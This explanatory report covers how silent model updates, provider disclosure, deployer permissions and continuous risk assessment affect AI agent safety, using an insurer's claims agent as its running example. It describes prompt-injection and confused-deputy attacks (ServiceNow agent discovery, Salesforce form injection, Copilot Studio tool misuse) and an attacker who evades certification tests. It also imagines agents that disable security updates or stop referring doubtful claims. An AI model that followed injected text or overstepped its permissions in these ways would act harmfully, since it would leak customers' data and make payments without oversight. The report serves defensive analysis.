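On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The company explained the change in a dialog box, and users could switch back with a command, but most kept the new default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April and called the change the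 wrong trade-off.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to speed up old sessions. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can refer back to why it made an edit or called a tool. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic also believes the bug made customers reach their usage limits sooner, because each request had to process text that the system would otherwise have cached. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

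On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added length limits to the system prompt. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After more complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

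Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Each change reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Neither the company's own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Some staff worked with builds that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the caching bug. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause.

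The API and the servers that run the models were unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* confirms that the model weights did not change either. But the changes reached the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents. Two companies using the same version of Opus 4.6 in March could therefore get different results if one called the API directly and the other built on the SDK. Pinning the model version would not have helped the second company.

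Customers could see the symptoms before Anthropic explained them. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Her findings broadly match the causes Anthropic later identified, though the company has not confirmed all her findings. From logs like these, a deployer can tell that something changed, but not whether the cause was a default, a bug or a prompt. A user quoted by InfoQ said that people working with the agent notice a drop in quality and correct it, whereas an automated pipeline may pass the errors on for several tasks.

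A lower reasoning setting might affect safety as well as quality. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. This suggests that safety results obtained at one reasoning setting may not hold at another, and the party that controls the default may not be the one that ran the tests. The experiment does not show that Claude Code became less safe in March, because Kaplan deliberately damaged the model and even a short stretch of reasoning hid most of the effect.

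Anthropic responded by promising to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, introduce risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version. It also opened channels on X and GitHub to explain product decisions. These measures should catch more faults before release, but they do not give customers advance notice of a new prompt or the option to keep the old one.

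### The serving faults of August 2025

Seven months earlier, the fault had been in Anthropic's servers, and customers who called the API directly were affected as well. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests, until a routine change in load balancing on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, sometimes made the model drop the most probable next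 word. This bug surfaced after engineers removed an earlier workaround that had hidden it.

In August 2025, customers got worse answers even though Anthropic kept its promise not to change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Anthropic had long emphasised this promise, as Willison noted at the time in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

The choice of host mattered more than the model version. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. A deployer could have avoided most of the problems by using the same model through another company, but could not have known this in advance.

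Anthropic received the first complaints in early August and opened an investigation at the end of the month. Its evaluations missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read customers' conversations, which made the bad answers harder to examine. Deployers have good reason to want such controls, so they may have to report faults themselves. On 12 September, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes, and five days later it closed the incident on its status page, in the entry *Model output quality* (2025).

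### What providers disclose

Both episodes became public because Anthropic chose to explain them. To see what providers disclose routinely, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The companies all offer their own models through an API, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

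All nine providers offer some dated or versioned model names, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the system answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluation. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. Customers cannot tell from the report which results apply to that version. Anthropic came closest, stating that it evaluated the final released version of Opus 4.7, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions.

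Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, which mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four (Abraham and Bucknall give both numbers) report changes in how existing versions behave, and two flag changes that matter for safety. None of the seven with a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is running. Six providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it by restricting competitors' use, so a customer that wants to test for changes itself may first need legal advice.

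The scores measure openness, not how often providers make silent updates. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not rescore them. The companies may hold information that they keep internal or disclose only in private agreements with large customers. For a deployer without such an agreement, the zero on verification is still the most important result, because even after reading a long safety report, the deployer has only the provider's word that the report applies to the system it uses.

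Some hosts already offer partial solutions. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash (a code computed from its contents) and lets customers use it to call old versions. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, but six other hosts in the study do not.

### Changes that outsiders have measured

Research on this problem began when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved in March and June 2023. Researchers making such a comparison must first measure how much results vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan calls this a null test and argues that most work on drift lacks the error analysis needed to interpret its results.

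Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming tasks to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each task three to five times. Results were fairly stable for authentication and database functions but not for tasks that required a strict data format. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing lists. A newer model can therefore be better overall and still break an application that depends on a particular format.

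They also report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. The evidence is weak because they worked by hand through Claude's website, which does not show exact versions, and some of their repeated runs passed once and failed once anyway. The results are more useful as a warning about moving between named models than as evidence that one model changed overnight.

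Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change in a model whose name stayed the same. In October 2025 they held long simulated conversations with gpt-5-chat-latest about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects, and compared them with results that another project had collected in August. Both sets used the same 14 opening prompts, and GPT-5 graded the answers. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as suggesting outside help. In October, helpful behaviour was clearly more common. Human graders, who assessed only the October conversations, found helpful behaviour about two and a half times as common as harmful behaviour.

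Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the two sets came from different teams. But the same comparison for GPT-4o showed roughly equal results in both months, which makes a fault in the method less likely. The best explanation is that OpenAI had updated the model. Kirgis and colleagues describe the version as unchanged, which is misleading because the name was an alias for whatever model ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* clearly warns that the company will regularly update the model behind the current equivalent, so a deployer that builds on it accepts that the model may change unexpectedly.

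The update also made the model safer, at least in these conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in a similar way in 2025. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) compares how often two preview versions and the final release tried to persuade people towards harmful acts. For physical violence and sexual assault of minors, the rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower in the final release. An organisation that refuses every update would miss improvements like these.

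### A dated GPT-4o version with opposite results

Deployers can expect the model behind an alias to change, but they choose dated versions to avoid such changes, so a change behind a dated version would be more serious. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports one in gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

In Liu's experiment, GPT-4o acted as a judge. Another model, from DeepSeek, answered questions using one of eleven strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one that followed a fixed strategy. If the chosen strategy won, the program increased its weight, and if it lost, the program reduced it, so that strategies the judge liked came up more often. Liu then measured whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to tasks about images (which the models received as text descriptions).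 The measure, called coupling, is

γ = ‖w(text→visual) − w(visual)‖ / ‖w(visual)‖

where w(visual) is the set of strategy weights after training on visual tasks alone, and w(text→visual) is the set after training on text first. A γ of zero means that the two sets are identical, while Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

In May 2026, eight runs of an experiment averaged 1.176, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs of the same experiment all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation, citing a significance test. The test is convincing evidence that the two batches differ, but it cannot identify the cause.

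The exact zeros suggest a fault in the experiment. The program picks strategies at random and changes a weight after every win or loss, so even a judge with very different preferences should leave the two sets slightly different. The simplest explanation for identical sets is that the weights never changed, which could happen if the judge's replies were empty or the program could not read them. The same software produced zeros in 97% of runs where a DeepSeek model judged its own answers and in 83% of one batch with an Alibaba model. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result of zero as a "data artifact".

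The failure more likely came from a fault in Liu's own program or at api2d, the intermediary that passed Liu's requests to GPT-4o, although an OpenAI update that changed the format of the replies could also have caused it. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through another intermediary, DMXAPI. The same dated version again showed strong coupling, at 1.254 in one set of five runs and 1.007 in another with a different learning rule. If OpenAI had altered the version in June, it would have had to restore the old behaviour within weeks. Liu calls the repeat a replication on the official API in one passage, but says in another that nobody attempted such a replication.

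The report therefore gives little reason to believe that OpenAI changed a dated model, but it does show how hard this is for outsiders to check. An intermediary can reroute requests, return stored answers or substitute another model under the same name, and neither Liu nor an ordinary customer can inspect what reached OpenAI.

### What version pinning protects

Pinning a model version protects a deployer when the provider puts new weights behind an existing alias, and gives the deployer time to test a new version against the old one before switching. When OpenAI introduced pinning in 2023, it acknowledged that a new model could be worse at some tasks and promised that, for a pinned version, "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". A post in the developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes the wording.

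Customers cannot always tell whether a model name refers to a fixed version by checking it for a date. gpt-5 is an alias, but since the 4.6 generation Anthropic has used undated names, such as claude-opus-4-6, for fixed versions. Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage but explain in another that names of that generation are fixed. Only five of the nine providers document a name that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of the dated version each alias currently refers to.

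Pinning cannot prevent the kinds of failure that affected Anthropic's customers. Customers who had pinned a dated version of Sonnet 4 in August 2025 were still exposed to the routing error, and a fixed model in Claude Code still received the new system prompt in April 2026. Pinning also does not cover the provider's safety filters, outside tools or the agent's memory. The promise of stable outputs is therefore best understood as applying to the model, not the whole service.

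A deployer can pin some of the other parts separately. Anthropic, for example, dates each version of its API. Starting with the version dated 21 October 2026, the API no longer accepts temperature, a setting many developers used to make answers less random. Older API versions still accept it, but recent Claude models reject any value other than the default. A customer that relied on the setting can keep using it only with an older model, and providers eventually retire older models.

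### Retirement and notice

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish retirement dates, but they promise different amounts of notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Specialised variants get three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for every publicly released model.

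| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Time given | Stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Six months | Six months |
| GPT-4o (two dated versions) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Three months | Six months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |

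OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with half the notice its policy promises for generally available models, and it lists no safety or compliance reason for the difference. The retirement also covers gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version used in Liu's experiment, so nobody will be able to repeat the test through OpenAI's standard API after 14 January. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by buying dedicated capacity.

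Anthropic's notice periods for retiring models have become more uniform and, for many models, shorter. It gave users of Claude 2.1 six months' notice in 2025, but every retirement it has announced since December of that year has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. It partly offsets this by publishing an earliest retirement date for each active model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, will remain available until at least 22 September 2027. The earliest date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in October 2026, so Anthropic could give 60 days' notice at any time.

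Products and platforms have their own retirement schedules. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, while the API stayed as it was. In June it gave just under six months' notice that it would retire Agent Builder, a tool customers had used to build agents. Those customers had to move their agents' designs to another product, even if the underlying model was still available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September.

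The notice may also not go directly to the deploying organisation. Anthropic emails customers who are actively using a model on its API and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. The insurer has no account with the model provider, so the email goes to its agent-platform provider. If that provider takes a month to choose a replacement and tell the insurer, the insurer has about 30 days left to find out whether the new model still refers doubtful claims to a handler.

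## What the deploying organisation configures and how it interacts with updates

The deployer sets which files the agent reads, which tools it calls and which actions wait for a person. The provider shapes how the model tends to behave, but these settings determine what that behaviour can affect. For example, a new model that refers fewer doubtful claims to a handler can cause an insurer losses only if the insurer lets the agent pay those claims without one.

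### Six choices and their consequences

Instructions set the agent's goal, and a badly chosen goal can weaken security even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates because they require restarts. They recommend narrow objectives, explicit lists of forbidden actions and limits the agent cannot override. If the insurer told its claims agent to settle every claim within two days, the agent might stop asking for missing documents.

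Data access determines what the agent can leak and whose text can influence it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. A claims agent that can open every file could attach any policyholder's medical report to a misdirected email. If it can open only the claim it is working on, the same mistake exposes one person's data. The agent must still read invoices and letters from strangers, so narrow access does not protect it from malicious text.

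Tools can do more than their names suggest. Tenable, a security company, built a test agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that handled reservations. One of its actions, "get item", appeared to retrieve a single record, but the agent could use the action repeatedly within one answer, and the agent disclosed several customers' card details. A deployer that approves tools by name would probably miss this.

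An agent uses credentials, such as keys and tokens, to identify itself to other systems. If the claims agent borrows a handler's account, the logs will attribute its payments to the handler. Giving the agent its own account avoids this, but the tools it calls may have wider rights than it does. Microsoft (2026) found that some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers carry out actions with their own rights instead of those of the user or agent. It rated 15% of remote MCP servers as severely insecure because they gave access to sensitive internal data and operations without requiring a login.

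Memory lets text from one task influence later ones, so the deployer has to decide what the agent may store and for how long. Manipulative text can come from ordinary businesses as well as criminals. Microsoft identified more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that could bias an AI assistant's recommendations without the user's knowledge. A repair firm could try to bias the claims agent in a similar way. The insurer might therefore let the agent remember which documents a claim still lacks, but not its assessments of which firms are trustworthy.

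Approval rules determine which of an agent's actions need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators to set these rules, never the agent. In practice, the product's default settings matter a great deal. According to Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, custom actions on Salesforce's agent platform can send emails and call outside services without human confirmation unless the operator turns confirmation on for each action. The operator therefore has to remember this setting whenever it adds a custom action.

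### Least privilege and permissions that accumulate

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply this to resources, operations and time, so the agent gets particular files, may do particular things with them, and loses access when the job ends. For the claims agent, that might mean permission to read one claim and make one payment, with credentials that expire once the claim closes.

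The principle of least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps, so its owner cannot list in advance everything it will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stalls and somebody widens them, and few people have a reason to narrow them again.

Suppose that in March the insurer lets the agent edit policy records so it can correct addresses after a merger. In June it adds permission to update bank details, because policyholders keep writing in about them. Both decisions are sensible, but the agent can now change the account on a policy and pay a claim into it, which most insurers would not let a single employee do. Nobody approved that combination, because each review covered only the new permission.

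Access often outlasts its purpose. O'Reilly cites a study in which 91% of respondents said that at least half of their privileged access was always on. The figure covers privileged access in general, and O'Reilly acknowledges that it does not mean every agent has too many rights. But it suggests that many companies are adding agents to systems where permanent access is already normal.

The timing of permission checks also matters. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer-support agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and then reuses the stored result. When an attacker compromises an outside scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. The attacker then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

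Permissions that an agent never uses can become risky when its model is updated. The old model may have ignored a tool because it was bad at using it, and the new version may be better. A deployer that reviews only past misuse will leave these permissions in place. It is safest to remove them before an update.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program induced to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. This doesn't require stealing a password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to every part of a company's file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the system checks what the agent is allowed to do but not who asked.

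The procurement agent in their earlier scenario was also a confused deputy. An attacker exploited the agent's broad rights through a low-risk tool to alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not have done. The damage could also spread, because other agents had come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

The tool's supplier may have been at fault for the first breach, but the organisation's configuration determined how much money was lost. An agent with read-only access to contracts could not have changed them. If payments had required separate approval, someone could have asked why the terms were different. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such losses occur.

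One remedy is to pass the requester's identity with every request and check that person's rights as well as the agent's. This would stop the employee who wanted the logs cleared. It would not work for the claims agent, because its job is to pay policyholders, who cannot issue those payments themselves. The insurer has to put conditions on the payment instead, for example that the recipient's account matches the policy and that the total paid on a claim stays within its cover.

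### Tools that change after approval

After the deployer has approved a tool, its supplier may update both the code and the description that the model reads when choosing between tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a reworded description could lead the model to send the insurer's data to a different service.

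Organisations are advised to keep an approved list of tools and versions and to verify it regularly. This works well for software that the deployer installs itself. A remote tool runs on the supplier's servers, where the deployer cannot inspect the code, so the list helps only if the supplier labels its versions and keeps the old ones running. The approval records may also be out of date. Jenkins and colleagues note that documentation often falls out of step with the software it describes, even in projects without AI.

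Each party can notice a different part of the change:

- The tool supplier knows what it changed, but not what its customers' agents do with the results.
- The agent-platform provider can compare a tool's current description with the approved one and hold back any tool whose description has changed. It cannot see new code on the supplier's server.
- The model provider receives the description and the results, but does not know what the deployer approved.
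- The deployer can compare the results with the facts.

The last of these is the most useful to the insurer. Suppose the document reader's supplier releases a version that treats a comma as a thousands separator. A bill for a replacement key, written as €4,50, now reaches the agent as €450, although neither the model nor the insurer's settings have changed. The amount is below the payment limit and looks plausible to the model provider. The insurer could catch the error by running fifty old invoices with known amounts through the reader every morning, which would cost very little.

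Such checks matter more as agents move from reading to acting. Microsoft describes MCP tools as the fastest-growing part of the agent supply chain. Jenkins and colleagues point out that another party may control the logs. The deployer may therefore be unable to get the evidence when something goes wrong.

### Who owns an insecure default

Some defaults are hard to defend. Mage AI is an open-source platform for running data and AI pipelines. Microsoft found that Mage AI's official installation package for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, exposed the application to the internet without a login. Visitors could run commands through an account with extensive rights. The customer could have changed these settings, but it had followed the developer's installation route.

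A dispute over ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks and other office processes, is less one-sided. Its Now Assist product lets agents find one another and share work. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, showed that a user could obtain the contents of a support ticket they had no right to read, because an administrator's agents fetched it using the administrator's rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

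This was possible because, by default, the standard models supported agent discovery, agents on the same channel joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to the others. Costello says the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options, which are "easy to overlook" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. AppOmni and The Hacker News paraphrase this position without quoting a spokesperson. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* adds that the company would not change the product.

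ServiceNow has a reasonable case. Customers pay for cooperation between agents and can restrict it. AppOmni itself says that the attack succeeds only when the agents' tools run without supervision, and that a setting that would force supervised tools to run autonomously is off by default. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

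But calling the weakness a configuration issue implies that the customer chose it. According to AppOmni, agents often join the same team without users realising, and most administrators do not know that the components behind agent discovery exist. Better documentation helps only the administrators who read it. ServiceNow could have protected the others by making new agents undiscoverable by default.

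Google responded similarly when XM Cyber reported that users with minimal permissions on Vertex AI could take over highly privileged accounts. It said the services were "working as intended". The customer is less responsible here than in the ServiceNow case, because Google creates and manages these accounts and often gives them broad permissions automatically.

Salesforce took a comparable position after Capsule Security found that text in a public form could make an Agentforce agent send out customer records. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the researchers said Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the leak "configuration-specific" because customers could have required human approval. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed insecure defaults. On its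 own website, Salesforce tells companies that use agents to make sure no AI model has unchecked authority.

CSO Online reports that Microsoft patched a similar weakness in Copilot Studio without requiring customers to do anything. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce later fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for emails that agents send. If that second-hand report is right, Salesforce could have protected its customers earlier by changing a default. It is unclear how much harm the weaknesses did. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classifies the case as an incident in which attackers exploited them, whereas CSO Online describes only the researchers' demonstrations.

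If vendors are responsible for their defaults until customers change them, responsibility should also shift when a customer makes an informed choice to keep a default. A paragraph in the documentation is weak evidence of such a choice. Vendors would have much stronger evidence if they used a screen to ask customers, when they connect a payment tool, whether the agent may use it without supervision. Vendors can fairly object that strict defaults irritate customers whose agents are harmless, and that these customers may learn to approve everything. They could limit the strict setting to tools that change records or send information out, the ones AppOmni recommends supervising.

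### An update meets an old permission

Even a carefully chosen setting can become unsafe when the model changes. In a normal month, the insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims below €500. It pays 600 itself and refers 400 to handlers as doubtful. The handlers refuse 64 of those (16%). The insurer has checked a sample of the automatic payments and is satisfied with them.

The model provider then releases a version that finishes more tasks without stopping to ask. Customers had complained that the old version interrupted them too often, and the provider's tests show better results with the new one. The agent-platform provider adopts the new version. The claims agent's instructions and permissions haven't changed, but it now pays 850 claims itself and refers only 150.

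If the 250 claims that no longer reach a handler are typical of the doubtful ones, the extra loss each month is

250 claims × 16% × €300 average payment = €12,000

or 40 payments that a handler would have refused. Each is below the limit and looks normal in the payment log.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A handler approves every payment | Handlers refuse the bad claims | The agent proposes more payments, and handlers refuse the bad ones |
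| The agent pays up to €500 alone | The agent refers doubtful claims, and handlers refuse the bad ones | The agent pays about 40 bad claims a month |

The loss occurs only when the update is combined with the €500 permission. The update would have been harmless at a company where handlers approve every payment, and the permission was acceptable with the old model, which referred the doubtful claims. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say more generally that security risks in agentic systems often arise from interactions between components, so analysing each component separately is insufficient.

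The permission was arguably unsafe from the start, because the insurer relied on the model's caution and had no fixed rule for doubtful claims. The payment system could have rejected any claim without a receipt, whichever model was running. But fixed rules cannot capture every reason to doubt a claim, and if they could, the insurer would have little need for an agent. Whenever a deployer lets an agent use judgement, it relies on the judgement of the particular model it tested.

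The new model might also judge doubtful claims more accurately than the old one. If it pays only the safest of them and gets 2% of those wrong, the insurer makes five bad payments a month, worth €1,500, and its handlers have 250 fewer claims to read. The insurer may well prefer that. It cannot tell from the number of payments alone which of these has happened, so handlers would have to review a sample of the claims the agent has started paying.

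To prevent the loss, the model provider would have needed to know that some customers rely on the model's tendency to ask as a safeguard on payments. It would not have needed to know about this insurer. It could measure how often each version calls a payment tool when documents are missing, and publish the difference.

The platform provider is best placed to connect the update with the permission, because it chooses the model version and can see that the agent has a payment tool. However, the €500 limit is in the insurer's own payment system. The insurer would have had to tell the platform provider that the agent can pay without approval, and the model provider would have had to tell it that the new version asks less often.

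The insurer would have needed the date of the change and a warning about what to test. It could then have required approval for every payment during the first weeks after it. Even without a warning, the insurer could have noticed that referrals fell from about 100 a week to fewer than 40, but only if someone was counting them, because handlers are unlikely to report that they have fewer claims to read.

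## Continuous risk assessment by each party

Continuous risk assessment means repeating an assessment whenever the system, its use or the threats to it change. Under one-off approval, an organisation tests a system only before launch. Periodic review adds tests at fixed intervals, such as every quarter. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) take the continuous view in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They define evaluation as establishing whether agents are fit for purpose both at deployment and throughout their lifecycles.

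Reviews on fixed dates suit systems that change slowly. The three faulty Claude Code changes of spring 2026 were live for about 34, 15 and 4 days. A company that held its quarterly reviews on 1 March and 1 June would have missed all three while they were live. Two were live on 31 March, but a review that day would have needed sensitive tests to catch them, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

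Specialists want better methods for continuous risk assessment. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects. A risk management framework for agents, with continuous monitoring, came tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell assessment or monitoring, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

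### Why nobody can list an agent's actions in advance

Banks have long kept inventories of their statistical models. For a credit scorecard, an assessor can write down every input, the formula and the range of outputs. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) explain in *Recursive Governance* that this fails for agents because they choose their tools while they run, may hand work to other agents and depend on a model that an outside company can change.

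The number of possible tool sequences grows very quickly with the number of steps an agent takes. An agent with ten tools that takes eight steps can call them in 100 million different sequences, not counting differences in what it writes in each call. Harmless behaviours can also become dangerous in combination, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. For example, a model that rounds amounts in its summaries does no damage until a payment tool uses those amounts.

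An assessor can therefore only sample an agent's judgement, but fixed limits are easier to check. The insurer's €500 payment limit holds for all 100 million sequences, so the assessor needs to examine only the payment system. The agent uses judgement to decide which claims to refer to a handler, and tests of those decisions cover only the cases the assessor tried. Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to models, tools and code can make even those results obsolete shortly after the assessment.

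### What a finite test leaves open

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) proved how much harm can follow a successful test if an attacker waits for the result. The proof assumes that, until the test ends, the system behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking. It also assumes that the attacker keeps access to the system after the test and can tell when the assessor has certified it, and that the assessor cannot withdraw the certificate and does not inspect what happens afterwards.

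Under these assumptions, no test can distinguish the two systems in time, even if the assessor adapts the test as it goes or chooses cases at random. For any such test, some attacker can cause an expected number of extra harmful events of at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

where H is the number of uninspected tasks that the certificate permits, v is the rate of harmful events during the attack, p is the normal rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum probability that an unattacked system passes. Suppose the insurer lets its certified agent handle 10,000 claims without inspection. An attacker can raise the rate of wrong payments from 1% to 5%, and a sound agent passes the test 95% of the time. The insurer should then expect at least 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.95 = 380 extra wrong payments. Testing for twice as long before certification changes none of these numbers.

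Longer tests support stronger claims about the period they cover, but the number of trials needed rises steeply. In one of Singh's robot simulations, harmful events occurred in 45% of normal trials. Ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 22,900 trials, but the experiment had allotted 40. Halving that margin would roughly quadruple the number of trials needed.

Singh also tried the attack on simulated banking agents that ran on a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini. It caused about two additional security violations in every four tasks after certification. In another experiment, a continuous monitor that could permanently revoke the certificate reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, though the agents also carried out fewer tasks.

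The theorem describes a worst case with a patient attacker, which most deployers will never face. An ordinary update creates a similar problem without an attacker, because tests that finished on Monday do not cover a change released on Tuesday. Both problems require the assessor to keep checking the system and be able to withdraw approval.

### The procedure and who does what

Published proposals each cover part of the procedure and assign most of the work to the deployer. Chishti and colleagues do so because a provider cannot anticipate what each customer's application requires. However, the deployer needs version names, notice and access to old versions, which only providers can supply. A workable division looks like this:

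| Step | Model and platform providers | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Give every version of the model and harness an identifier | Lists each agent's versions, instructions, tools, permissions and links to other agents |
| Triggers | Announce changes, including changes to prompts and safety filters | Tests after a notice, after its own changes and on a regular schedule |
| Fixed regression set | Test general behaviour, such as asking before acting, and publish results for each version | Keeps past cases with known correct outcomes |
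| Fresh cases | Look for new kinds of failure and attack | Adds recent cases from its own work |
| Comparison | Publish how much results vary when nothing has changed | Runs the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Decision | Decide whether to release | Decides whether to adopt, wait or refuse |
| Staged release | Start with a small share of customers and tell them | Starts with a small share of work under stricter approval |
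| Rollback | Keep the old version running | Switches back and corrects what the agent did in the meantime |

The inventory has to be detailed enough to reveal a change. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose using software to scan each agent's configuration and record its model version, tools, dependencies on other agents and a hash of its system prompt. The hash changes whenever the prompt's text does. The insurer can hash its own instructions but not a platform's hidden prompt, so the platform provider would have to supply an identifier for that prompt.

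*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls for reassessment after a new model or version, changes to prompts or to how the system ranks documents, and major updates to the documents. An agent also needs reassessment when it gains new tools or wider permissions. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose checking the provider's model version every hour for the riskiest agents and every week for the least risky. These checks find only the changes that a provider labels, so the deployer also needs to run a short test on a schedule, even when no one has announced a change.

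The deployer reruns the fixed regression set unchanged after each trigger. The set should combine core tasks with past failures. The insurer might choose 500 settled claims, including frauds that the agent once missed, for which experienced handlers have agreed on the right outcome. It would run them in a copy of the system that cannot send money. The insurer should check for broken rules, such as a payment without a receipt, rather than differences in wording, which are normal between runs.

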